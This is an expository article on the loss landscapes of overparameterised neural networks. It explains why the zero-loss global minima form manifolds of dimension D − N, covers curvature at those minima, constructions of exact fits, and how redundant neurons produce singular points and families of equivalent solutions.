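# The global minima of overparameterised neural networks: their geometry and the sparse solutions among them

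## Zero training loss, spare weights and sparse networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes one or more outputs, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers, called labels, on a collection of examples. Many networks have more weights than the examples can determine. In that case, infinitely many settings of the weights usually reproduce the training labels exactly.

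A single number, the training loss, measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Most of the theory uses half the sum of the squared errors,

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where w is the list of all D weights, xᵢ is the i-th of the n training inputs, yᵢ is its label and f is the output of the network. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with D dimensions, weight space, and the loss gives every point a height. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from a random point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A global minimum is a point where the loss is as low as it gets anywhere. A local minimum is only lower than (or level with) its surroundings, so a method that always walks downhill can get stuck there at a high loss.

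Squares cannot be negative, so this loss is never below zero, and it equals zero only when every output equals its label, an exact fit also called interpolation. The zero-loss set, M, consists of all the weight settings that achieve this. If M is not empty, its points are the global minima. Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights, which moves the minima, but the loss here has none.

### Spare unknowns

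Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, treat training as the job of solving a system of equations, with the weights as the unknowns. The simplest case with unknowns to spare is one linear equation in three unknowns:

x + y + z = 1.

The solutions of x + y + z = 1 form a plane, since any choice of x and y gives a solution with z = 1 − x − y. Moving from the solution (1, 0, 0) along (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) or any combination of the two keeps the sum at 1. The loss ½(x + y + z − 1)² is zero on this plane and increases with distance from it. Adding a second, independent equation such as x = y reduces the solutions to a line, and a third independent equation reduces them to a point.

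N independent linear equations in D unknowns have a flat solution set of dimension D − N. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) gives a larger example with 1,000 unknowns in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten equations leave a solution set of dimension 990.

The subtraction works only if the equations are independent. Adding 2x + 2y + 2z = 2 to the first equation changes nothing, and adding x + y + z = 2 leaves no solutions. A neural network's equations are also not linear in the weights, so its solution set is generally curved, and a theorem is needed to show that its dimension is still D − N for almost all data.

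### Counting equations against weights

To fit n training examples exactly, a network with k outputs has to satisfy one equation per output per example, or N = kn equations in total. It is overparameterised when its number of parameters, D, is greater than N.

*Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (2024) explains, for networks built from smooth functions, why D should be compared with kn and not with n alone. As the weights vary, the outputs on the training set trace out a collection of points in a kn-dimensional space, with one coordinate per output per example. With fewer than kn weights, that collection has zero volume, much as a curve has zero area in a plane, so labels picked at random will miss it and no setting of the weights will fit them exactly. Having more than kn weights does not guarantee a fit, because no network of any size can fit two examples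 with identical inputs and different labels. For distinct inputs and a single output, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) show in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that 2n + p weights are enough to fit any labels, where p is the number of coordinates in an input.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, looked for the crossover in practice. They trained networks with one hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output) on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, so N was 40,000. The training loss fell to about zero when the number of weights reached 40,000, or roughly 50 hidden neurons in their architecture. They also pointed out that, by this count, a network would need around a billion weights for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand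 classes. Many ImageNet networks had fewer.

Many authors use "overparameterised" more loosely and compare the number of weights only with the number of examples, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) does. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten classes, had 1,735,178 weights, which is about 35 per example but only 3.5 per equation.

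That network classified every training image correctly, even after the experimenters had replaced all the labels with random ones. But correct classification is a weaker requirement than zero loss, because the right class only has to get the highest score. This requirement is a list of inequalities, and if they hold strictly, they still hold after a small enough change to the weights in any of the D directions. This is presumably why a network with far fewer than a billion weights could still classify 95.2% of ImageNet's training images correctly under random labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it at finite weights. Exact statements about M therefore mostly concern squared error, and for trained classifiers they are an idealisation.

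The largest models may not be overparameterised. Liu and colleagues noted that networks with billions or trillions of weights often train on so much data that the number of equations is comparable to the number of weights. They call such systems "almost" overparameterised. The loss landscape looks as if exact solutions exist until the loss gets small, but there may be none.

### A network with four weights

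Most of what follows can be checked by hand on a very small network. It has one input, two neurons and one output. Neuron 1 multiplies the input by u1, and the output multiplies the result by v1; neuron 2 does the same with u2 and v2; the output is the sum. There is one training example, with input 1 and label 1. The prediction is u1·v1 + u2·v2, and the loss is

L = ½(u1·v1 + u2·v2 − 1)².

The four-weight example has D = 4 and N = 1. Neurons in real networks also apply a nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The example omits this function but still shows much of the interesting behaviour, because its weights multiply each other.

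With settings written as (u1, v1, u2, v2), the points (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, ½, 1, ½) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) all fit the example exactly. The midpoint of the first and last is the origin, where the prediction is 0 and the loss is ½. A flat set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the solution set is not flat like the plane.

The loss has no slope in any direction at the origin, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move. The origin is a saddle point rather than a minimum, because the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Raising u1 and v1 together lowers the loss, while raising u1 and lowering v1 by the same amount increases it.

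### Different weights, same function

All the weight settings in M give the same outputs on the training inputs, but they can give different outputs on other inputs. In the four-weight example, however, they give the same output on every input. The output for an input x is (u1·v1 + u2·v2)x, so the infinitely many zero-loss settings all compute the function f(x) = x.

Some of this redundancy comes from changes to the weights that leave the function of a ReLU network the same at every input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes two such changes: swapping two neurons in the same layer with their connections, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c while dividing its outgoing weights by c. Both apply to the four-weight example, but they do not account for all of M, because rescaling preserves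 the products u1·v1 and u2·v2 and swapping only exchanges them. They therefore cannot turn (1, 1, 0, 0), where only neuron 1 contributes to the output, into (1, ½, 1, ½), where both neurons contribute equally.

Rescaling also fails for many other kinds of neuron. For networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function), Sussmann proved in 1992 that if no neuron is redundant, swapping neurons and flipping their signs are the only ways to change the weights and keep the function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) starts from this result. Each such function therefore corresponds to a finite number of weight settings. If the solutions of such a network form a continuous surface, moving along it must change the function, except possibly where some neurons are redundant.

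An old test problem, XOR, shows how far apart two solutions can be. The inputs are pairs of zeros and ones, and the label is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Writing relu for the ReLU, here are two networks with two neurons each that fit all four examples:

- relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)
- relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1)

At the input (½, ½), which is not in the training set, the top network gives 0 and the bottom one gives 1. Gradient descent also produces networks that disagree in this way. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that training from random starting points gave six distinct two-neuron solutions to XOR, in two families that compute different functions.

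What it means for a network to have "many" solutions depends on whether reorderings of the same neurons count as different solutions. Ten neurons can be put in 3,628,800 orders, so a sparse network with ten distinct neurons in a layer appears at 3,628,800 points in weight space, though for most purposes these are all the same network.

### What counts as a small solution

People who hope for a small network hidden inside a large one can mean quite different things by it.

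A weight-sparse solution has few nonzero weights. The list of weights that are allowed to be nonzero is its support, or mask, and a network with D weights has 2ᴰ possible supports (*Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning*, 2025). That is 16 for the four-weight example and a number with hundreds of thousands of digits for the CIFAR-10 network above. A neuron-sparse solution has few neurons that affect the output. In a ReLU network, setting all the weights into a neuron to zero, including its constant term, makes its output zero, so the weights leading out of it have no effect. A network can lose 90% of its weights without losing any neurons. The distinction matters in practice because graphics processors handle small dense matrices well but gain little speed from zeros scattered at random.

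Deleting whole neurons can require a much larger starting network than deleting individual weights. In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) start from a random ReLU network with one hidden layer and try to imitate a single ReLU neuron to within an error ε by deleting parts of the network, without training. The number of hidden neurons they need at the start grows like log(1/ε) if they can delete individual weights, but at least like 1/ε if they can only delete whole neurons. Reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore takes at most about twice as many neurons with weight deletion and about a thousand times as many with neuron deletion, as long as the input has enough coordinates. The proof doesn't cover how much accuracy retraining the surviving neurons could recover.

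In a third sense, a network is sparse if a few numbers are enough to describe it, even when none of its weights are zero. Li and colleagues started a network from random weights and let training move them only within a randomly oriented subspace of low dimension. For a digit classifier with 199,210 weights, 750 adjustable numbers were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training, which is still a long way from an exact fit. The trained network has as many nonzero weights as before and runs no faster, but it can be stored as two random seeds and 750 numbers. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) uses the curvature of the loss and the direction in which the solution lies to estimate how many adjustable numbers a problem needs.

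The four-weight example has solutions with few nonzero weights, few working neurons or few free parameters. The setting (1, 1, 0, 0) has two nonzero weights and one working neuron. If all four weights must equal the same number t, only one free parameter remains, and t = 1/√2 solves the problem with no zero weights and both neurons working.

Li and colleagues note that removing weights also confines the solution to a subspace, but one that runs along the coordinate axes and through the origin. They chose random subspaces partly because a subspace in that special position might be unusually likely or unlikely to intersect the solution set. The success of random subspaces is therefore weak evidence about the subspaces produced by removing weights.

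### Isolated valleys or a continuous surface

For a long time most researchers did not expect the solutions to form a surface. They pictured a rugged landscape with separate valleys, many of which ended well above the lowest loss. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) describe the common belief that these poor local minima made training hard, and argue that saddle points were the real obstacle. At a local minimum the loss must not curve downward in any direction, which is exponentially unlikely in a random landscape with many dimensions, except where the loss is already close to its lowest value. They tested small networks trained on downsampled images and found, as predicted, that points where the gradient was zero had a larger share of downward directions when their loss was higher.

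That made bad valleys less of a worry, but each good valley was still pictured with its own lowest point. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) noted that the literature typically drew minima as points at the bottom of strictly convex valleys. Cooper's *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) took isolated global minima as the natural first guess and proved that this guess is usually wrong when there are more weights than equations.

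The older picture of isolated minima is still fair for networks with fewer weights than equations. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) describes isolated minima, with the loss curving up around each, when weights are scarce, and manifolds of exact fits when weights are plentiful. A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when viewed closely enough around any of its points, as the Earth's surface does. Both kinds of minima can also occur in one landscape. Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, draws a loss surface with a curve of global minima and, off to one side, an isolated local minimum where training could get stuck. A review by Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describes the global minima of highly overparameterised networks as typically forming connected manifolds.

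Whether overparameterised networks have many different sparse solutions depends on the shape of the zero-loss set as well as its size. The plane x + y + z = 1 meets all three axes, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so it contains three solutions with a single nonzero entry, each in a different place. By analogy, a flat solution set with a million dimensions could be expected to contain a huge number of points where most of the weights are zero, with different weights nonzero at each. But a network's solution set is generally curved, and a curved surface can have just as many dimensions and miss the axes entirely.

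## When the global minima form a manifold, and of what dimension

*Global Minima of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2021; preprint 2018) proves that, for almost all training data, the zero-loss set M is a smooth manifold of dimension D − N, possibly empty. This is the dimension that N independent linear equations would give, even though M is curved. The theorem covers any architecture with more weights than equations, as long as the outputs are infinitely differentiable functions of the weights. "Almost all" excludes only a set of data with zero volume, so an arbitrarily small change to the labels removes any exception.

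A toy model with two weights shows all the cases. Let the prediction be u² + v² and let there be one training example, so the expected dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. If the label is 1, M is a circle, which is a smooth curve. If the label is −1, M is empty, and it stays empty under small changes to the label. The only exceptional label is 0, for which M is the single point (0, 0) and has dimension 0. Raising the label from 0 to 0.0001 turns the point into a circle of radius 0.01, and lowering it at all makes M empty.

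### The proof

Cooper's proof starts by defining H(w) as the list of the N differences between the network's outputs at weights w and the labels. H maps the D-dimensional weight space to an N-dimensional space of errors. M is the set of weights where H(w) = 0, and the loss is half the squared length of H(w).

The Jacobian J is an N × D matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which error i changes as weight j increases. If J has rank N, meaning its rows are linearly independent, then small changes to the weights can change the errors in any combination. This is the nonlinear counterpart of having independent equations. A point r in error space is a regular value if J has rank N at every w for which H(w) = r. If no w satisfies H(w) = r, then r also counts as regular, which is why the theorem allows M to be empty.

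Suppose that zero is a regular value. By the implicit function theorem, near any point of M, N of the weights are smooth functions of the other D − N, just as z is a function of x and y on the plane x + y + z = 1. The D − N weights can vary freely near that point and determine the rest, so M has dimension D − N. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses the general form of this argument, the preimage theorem, and gives the dimension as that of the domain minus that of the codomain.

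If zero is not a regular value, we can make it one by changing the labels slightly. By Sard's theorem, the values that are not regular have zero volume in error space, so there are regular values r arbitrarily close to zero. Adding the i-th entry of r to the i-th label changes the list of errors from H(w) to H(w) − r. The new list is zero exactly where H(w) = r, so zero is now a regular value and the previous step applies.

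Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives a slightly stronger version, in which the inputs stay fixed and almost every list of labels works. The exceptions are exactly the outputs that the network produces at weight settings where J has rank below N, and by Sard's theorem these have zero volume. Musat also states that the network needs D − N + 1 continuous derivatives. The review *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) assumes only one, which is too few for Sard's theorem when D is greater than N. The difference doesn't matter for tanh networks, because tanh has derivatives of every order.

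A more important limitation is that the theorem covers almost every list of real-valued labels, while class labels are usually zeros and ones. A dataset has only finitely many possible lists of zeros and ones, and a finite set has zero volume, so the theorem does not rule out that the actual labels of a classification dataset are exceptional. It does imply that adding random noise of one part in a billion to the labels would make them unexceptional with probability one.

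In the four-weight example, H(w) = u1·v1 + u2·v2 − 1 and J is the single row (v1, u1, v2, u2). This row is zero only at the origin, where the prediction is 0, so every label other than 0 is regular. With the label 1, M is a three-dimensional surface in four-dimensional space. Wherever v1 is not zero, the implicit function is u1 = (1 − u2·v2)/v1. With the label 0, the origin would belong to M, and M would not be smooth there. Such points are closely tied to redundant neurons, which come up in the next section.

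A manifold may consist of several separate pieces. For example, with one neuron, the condition u1·v1 = 1 gives a hyperbola with two branches. Cooper's theorem gives the dimension of the pieces but not their number.

### Curvature at the minima

The same Jacobian determines how the loss curves around M. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along D mutually perpendicular directions. Differentiating L = ½|H(w)|² twice gives

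Hessian = JᵀJ + Σᵢ Hᵢ(w)·∇²Hᵢ(w),

where Hᵢ is the i-th error and ∇²Hᵢ is its own matrix of second derivatives. On M every error is zero, so only JᵀJ is left. The curvature in a direction d is then |Jd|², which is never negative and is zero exactly when moving along d leaves all N outputs unchanged to first order. If J has rank N, these directions form a space of dimension D − N, and they are the directions that run along M. At each such point the Hessian therefore has N positive eigenvalues, D − N zero eigenvalues and no negative ones.

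For the four-weight example, JᵀJ has rank one, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is u1² + v1² + u2² + v2². At (u1, v1, u2, v2) = (1, 1, 0, 0), this eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector (1, 1, 0, 0), and the three flat directions are (1, −1, 0, 0) and the u2 and v2 axes. The eigenvalue is 2.5 at (1, ½, 1, ½) and about 100 at (10, 1/10, 0, 0), even though all three settings compute f(x) = x.

Cooper's 2018 paper cites two early measurements of the Hessian's eigenvalues in trained networks, one by Chaudhari and colleagues and one by Wu, Zhu and E, who trained several small deep networks. Both groups found that many eigenvalues were close to zero where training ended, while others were positive and a few were negative. Before Cooper's paper, Wu, Zhu and E had conjectured that the near-zero eigenvalues reflected a high-dimensional solution manifold.

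That is fairly weak evidence for the exact count. Negative eigenvalues are impossible at a global minimum, so the networks that had them were not quite at one. A computed eigenvalue of 0.000001 could be a true zero or a small positive number. Also, the count does not always predict that most eigenvalues are zero. A network with 1.3 times as many weights as equations should have exact zeros in only about a quarter of its directions, so if nearly all of its eigenvalues looked like zero, the theorem would not explain most of them.

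The Hessian can also have zero eigenvalues at points that are not minima. Cooper showed in a 2020 paper on critical points that networks with at least four layers of weights have a family of points where the gradient vanishes and the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and D − 1 zeros. At these points the network gives the same output for every input, so it cannot fit the data exactly unless all the labels are equal.

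### Showing that an exact fit exists

The theorem holds trivially when M is empty, so the existence of at least one solution needs a separate proof. Cooper proves it for a network whose last hidden layer has at least n neurons and whose activation (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies) is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones, such as a ReLU with its corner smoothed off.

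The construction first projects every input onto a line, chosen so that the n examples land at different places. It then gives each neuron a threshold between two neighbouring examples. Take three examples that land at 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at ½, 1½ and 2½, and use the ReLU itself for simple arithmetic. The neurons' outputs are

- example at 1: ½, 0, 0
- example at 2: 1½, ½, 0
- example at 3: 2½, 1½, ½

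The first example switches on only the first neuron, the second switches on the first two, and so on. This lets one choose the output weights one at a time. If the labels are 1, 0 and 1, the first output weight has to be 2. The second has to be −6, to cancel the 3 that the first neuron contributes to the second example, and the third has to be 10. Each choice leaves the outputs on earlier examples unchanged, so this works for any labels and any number of distinct inputs. In a deeper network, one neuron per layer is enough to carry the projected values forward to the last hidden layer. For k outputs, Cooper proposes k copies of the network, but the same n neurons would suffice, because each output has its own weights on them.

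*Interpolation property of shallow neural networks* extends the result to smooth activations other than low-degree polynomials. Some such exclusion is necessary because a network with a linear activation is itself linear, so it cannot fit three points that do not lie on a line.

The weight count suggests that far fewer than one neuron per example are needed. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (Madden and Thrampoulidis, 2023) proves that, for generic inputs with p coordinates, an even number m of hidden neurons can fit any n real labels once m·p is at least 2n, which is about twice as many weights as equations. For two or more hidden layers, *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* shows that about 2√(2n) neurons are enough if they are arranged well, again giving roughly 2n weights between two hidden layers of equal size.

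Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, write down exact solutions for deep networks without any training. They require every hidden layer to be as wide as the input, and the input to have more coordinates than there are examples. These conditions are demanding, since linear regression could already fit generic data with that many input coordinates. In one version, the middle layers' weight matrices can be any invertible matrices, and the first matrix, the last matrix and the constant terms are chosen to fit the data. Chen and Moore are more interested in how depth affects training. In a deep network J can lose rank during training, so gradient descent may fail to reach a solution even though one exists.

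The curved solution sets of very wide networks also contain flat parts. If the hidden weights are fixed, the equations for the output weights are linear. Cooper's 2020 paper uses this to show that when every hidden layer has more than n neurons and the last one has m, each point of M lies on a flat piece of M with dimension at least (m + 1 − n)·k. With 1,000 examples, 1,500 neurons in the last hidden layer and one output, the dimension is at least 501. The comparison with the plane x + y + z = 1 is exact at least on these pieces.

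### The count for MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each image with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Under squared error with one output per class, the number of equations N is 600,000. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 784·100 + 100 + 100·10 + 10 = 79,510 weights, including the constant terms. This is more than the number of images, so the network is overparameterised by the looser definition. But it is only 13% of N, so Cooper's theorem does not apply. With 1,000 hidden neurons there are 795,010 weights, and M, if it is not empty, has dimension 195,010 for almost all labels.

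Each hidden neuron adds 795 weights, which puts the crossover at 755 neurons:

| Hidden neurons | Weights D | D − N | Exact fit to all 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79,510 | −520,490 | impossible for almost all labels |
| 755 | 600,235 | 235 | the count allows one |
| 1,000 | 795,010 | 195,010 | the count allows one |
| 1,540 | 1,224,310 | 624,310 | exists for generic images |
| 60,000 | 47,700,010 | 47,100,010 | exists for any distinct images |

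The 1,540 comes from applying Madden and Thrampoulidis's bound to one output, which gives 154 neurons, and placing ten such networks side by side. The figure is rough because MNIST images are not generic. Some corner pixels are black in every image, so the weights attached to them count towards D and add dimensions to M but do not help fit the data.

The network with 1,000 hidden neurons has enough weights by this count, and it very likely has an exact solution, though none of these constructions proves it. In the experiment by Belkin and colleagues on 4,000 of these images, the training loss reached about zero once D matched N. For a network with too few weights, an exact fit that is impossible for almost all labels may still be possible for the real ones. Chen and Moore point to earlier constructions in which such networks, given enough depth, fit strongly clustered data exactly. Handwritten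 digits are somewhat clustered, but probably not cleanly enough for these constructions to apply.

### Corners, other losses and penalties

ReLU networks do not satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition, because the output has a corner wherever some neuron's input is exactly zero on some training example. Musat notes that these corners divide weight space into finitely many regions, and that the network is smooth inside each one. Applying the proof to each region separately shows that, for almost all labels, M consists of smooth pieces of dimension D − N. The pieces can meet at an angle. For example, if the prediction is relu(u) + v and the label is 1, M is the line v = 1 where u is negative and the line v = 1 − u where u is positive, with a bend at u = 0. The corners have zero volume in weight space, but so does M, so this does not imply that M avoids them.

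With cross-entropy and ordinary class labels, M is always empty. Write z for the network's score on an example whose label is 1. The loss on that example is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps decreasing as z increases and never reaches a minimum. If some weight setting classifies every example correctly, scaling up its output layer brings the total loss ever closer to zero, so there is no global minimum at finite weights. For a linear classifier whose inputs vary in every direction, *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) shows that the minimum is finite and unique when the examples cannot be separated, as in the older picture of an isolated minimum.

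With soft labels, the global minima form a manifold again. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to z is σ(z) − ℓ, where ℓ is the label and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the predicted probability, so a label strictly between 0 and 1 has exactly one best score. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses this fact in one of its proofs. For a label of 0.9 that score is about 2.2, and the solution set of the four-weight example is u1·v1 + u2·v2 ≈ 2.2, another three-dimensional surface. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) studies a linear model trained on another model's probabilities, and finds that the minimisers are all the weights that reproduce the other model's scores on the training inputs. With k classes there are only k − 1 equations per example, since adding the same number to all k scores does not change the probabilities. For MNIST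 this would lower N to 540,000.

Weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, changes the minima more drastically. In the four-weight example, it shrinks the three-dimensional surface of minima to the circle u1 = v1, u2 = v2, u1² + u2² = 1 − 2λ (for λ below ½). Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023) proved in *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions* that wide enough linear networks generally keep a continuum of minima under weight decay, because rotating the neurons of a hidden layer into each other changes neither the function nor the penalty.

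They also considered giving every weight its own penalty strength. For any network with a smooth activation, almost every choice of strengths leaves only isolated minima. In the four-weight example, penalising neuron 2 slightly more than neuron 1 reduces the circle to two points, both with neuron 2 switched off. Bottman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary weight decay also isolates the minima of nonlinear networks, but the question is open. M remains a useful approximation if the penalty is small. Musat proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) started on M stays within any chosen distance of M if λ is small enough.

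Noise in the labels is harmless when the network has more weights than it needs to fit them. Random noise on real-valued labels even guarantees, with probability one, that the labels are not exceptional. But noise matters as the number of examples grows. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) studies networks with quadratic activations on labels from a network of the same kind. The weights that generated the labels fit any number of examples exactly if there is no noise, but with noise, exact fits disappear beyond a certain number of examples.

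### Large language models

Large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and their training data inevitably contains identical inputs with different labels. Every document starts from the same empty context, but documents start with different words. A network produces only one set of predictions for a given context, so it cannot match all of these labels, and M would be empty under squared error no matter how many weights the network had.

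Some large language models also fail the requirement of having more weights than equations. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The largest model in Alibaba's first Qwen3 release, from April 2025, has 235 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Even with one equation per token, that is about 15 equations per weight for Kimi K2 and 150 for the Qwen3 model. Both models score more than 100,000 possible next tokens at each step, so the full count kn is larger by that factor. They also may not depend smoothly on their weights, because they route each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the routing can switch abruptly as the weights change.

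The picture can still apply when someone retrains such a model on a small dataset. Fitting one score to each of 10,000 distinct examples under squared error gives only 10,000 equations. If an exact fit exists and the routing doesn't change nearby, the solutions around it generically form a manifold with almost as many dimensions as the model has adjustable weights.

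## Redundant neurons and the points where the solution set is not smooth

Cooper's theorem allows the zero-loss set M to be non-smooth for an exceptional set of labels. The easiest way to find such labels is to pick ones that a smaller network can fit.

Suppose a single neuron predicts u·v for an example with label 0. A network with no neurons would also fit this example, since it always outputs 0. M is the set where u·v = 0, which is the two coordinate axes. At every point except the origin, M looks like a line when magnified enough. At the origin it looks like a cross at any magnification, so the origin is a singular point. If the label is 0.0001 instead, M is the hyperbola u·v = 0.0001, whose two branches are smooth and pass about 0.014 from the origin.

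With label 0, the equation of the four-weight example is u1·v1 + u2·v2 = 0. Multiplying all four weights of a solution by the same number gives another solution, so M is a cone made of straight lines through the origin. M is three-dimensional and contains all four coordinate axes, because both products are zero when only one weight is nonzero. The axes give M four independent tangent directions at the origin, but a smooth three-dimensional surface has only three at each point, so the origin is singular. The rest of the cone is smooth because the Jacobian is zero only at the origin.

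Roughly speaking, singular points appear when the network left after removing redundant neurons fits the data despite having fewer weights than equations. A redundant neuron alone does not make a point singular. With label 1, the solution (1, 1, 0, 0) also has a neuron that does nothing, yet M is smooth there. The remaining neuron has two weights, which is more than enough for one equation. With label 0, no weights remain, and the network still fits the example.

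### Changing the weights and keeping the function

A network with one hidden layer of m neurons and one output computes

f(x) = v1·φ(u1·x) + … + vm·φ(um·x),

where uᵢ is the list of p weights into neuron i, vᵢ is its output weight and φ is the activation. Swapping neurons and rescaling ReLU neurons both leave f unchanged. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, separate discrete symmetries like swapping, which produce scattered copies of a solution, from continuous ones like rescaling, which produce whole curves or surfaces of solutions.

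In some linear networks (networks with no activation), the continuous symmetries account for every dimension of M. Suppose there are two h × h weight matrices and h linearly independent examples, each with h outputs, whose labels are also linearly independent. Then D = 2h², N = h² and M has dimension h². Zhao and colleagues prove that one can get from any solution to any other by mixing the hidden neurons with an invertible h × h matrix and undoing the mixture in the next layer. That matrix has h² entries, as many as M has dimensions.

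Rescaling accounts for much less of M in a ReLU network, only one dimension per hidden neuron. For the MNIST network with 1,000 hidden neurons, that is 1,000 of M's 195,010 dimensions. Moving along most of the other dimensions presumably changes what the network computes on new images.

Two more changes are possible if the network has a neuron to spare:

- Duplicate a neuron and split its output weight. If the original has weights (u, v), the two copies both have incoming weights u, and their output weights can be any two numbers that add up to v, including 3v and −2v.
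- Add a neuron with output weight zero. Its incoming weights can be anything.

Together, these two moves connect (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, ½, 1, ½), two solutions of the four-weight example that swapping and rescaling could not connect. At (1, 1, 0, 0) the output weight of neuron 2 is zero, so its incoming weight can move freely from 0 to 1. The two neurons are then duplicates, so half of the output weight can move from neuron 1 to neuron 2. The network computes f(x) = x throughout.

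Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, call a weight setting irreducible if no two neurons have the same incoming weights and no output weight is zero. Any other setting is reducible. Merging two neurons with the same incoming weights by adding their output weights, or deleting a neuron whose output weight is zero, removes one neuron without changing the function. Repeating these steps eventually gives an irreducible network.

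This definition covers every redundancy only for some activations. Two tanh neurons with opposite incoming weights can be merged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With no activation, any two neurons with a single input can be merged, so (1, ½, 2, ¼) counts as irreducible even though one neuron could replace both. Şimşek and colleagues exclude linear and ReLU networks, where rescaling would add further solutions.

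### One small network inside a wider one

Şimşek and colleagues assume that r is the smallest number of neurons that can fit the data exactly, and that the fit with r neurons is unique up to reordering them. In a network of width r, M then consists of r! isolated points. They call any wider network overparameterised, even if it has fewer weights than equations.

One can construct a solution of width m > r by making each neuron either a copy of one of the r original neurons or a spare. Each original neuron needs at least one copy, and the output weights of its copies must add up to the original output weight. Spares form groups, and the neurons in each group share incoming weights, which can be anything. The output weights in each group add up to zero, so a spare in a group of its own has output weight zero.

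Each assignment of roles gives a flat piece of M, called an affine subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. If there are j groups of spares, its dimension is (m − r − j) + j·p. The number of these subspaces is

T(r, m) = Σ C(m, s) · G(r, m − s) · B(s), summed over s from 0 to m − r.

Here s is the number of spares and C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose them. B(s) is the number of ways to sort them into groups, which is 1, 1, 2 and 5 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. G(r, q) is the number of ways to share q neurons among the r originals so that each gets at least one:

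G(r, q) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) · C(r, i) · i^q, summed over i from 1 to r.

The smallest case, T(1, 2), is easy to do by hand. Let the original neuron have incoming weights u* and output weight v*, and write a two-neuron setting as (u1, v1, u2, v2). There are three subspaces:

- both neurons are copies: (u*, v1, u*, v2) with v1 + v2 = v*, which is a line
- neuron 2 is a spare: (u*, v*, u2, 0) with any u2, which has dimension p
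- neuron 1 is a spare: (u1, 0, u*, v*) with any u1, which also has dimension p

So T(1, 2) = 3. The line meets the other two subspaces at (u*, v*, u*, 0) and (u*, 0, u*, v*). If there are no other solutions, these two crossings are the singular points of M. A path through both crossings connects the two orderings of the neurons without leaving M.

For T(2, 3), there are G(2, 3) = 6 subspaces without spares. With one spare, there are 3 choices of spare and G(2, 2) = 2 ways to assign the other neurons, which adds 6 for a total of 12. The same calculation gives T(3, 4) = 36 + 24 = 60. With exactly one extra neuron, the formula simplifies to (r + 1)!·(r + 2)/2. A ten-neuron solution has 3.6 million reorderings, which become about 240 million subspaces in a network of width eleven. For networks with several hidden layers, Şimşek and colleagues multiply the values of T for each layer to get the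 number of subspaces.

Every point on these 240 million subspaces computes the same function. Up to reordering the neurons, there are only eleven kinds of subspace. In ten of them the extra neuron duplicates one of the others, and in the eleventh it contributes nothing to the output.

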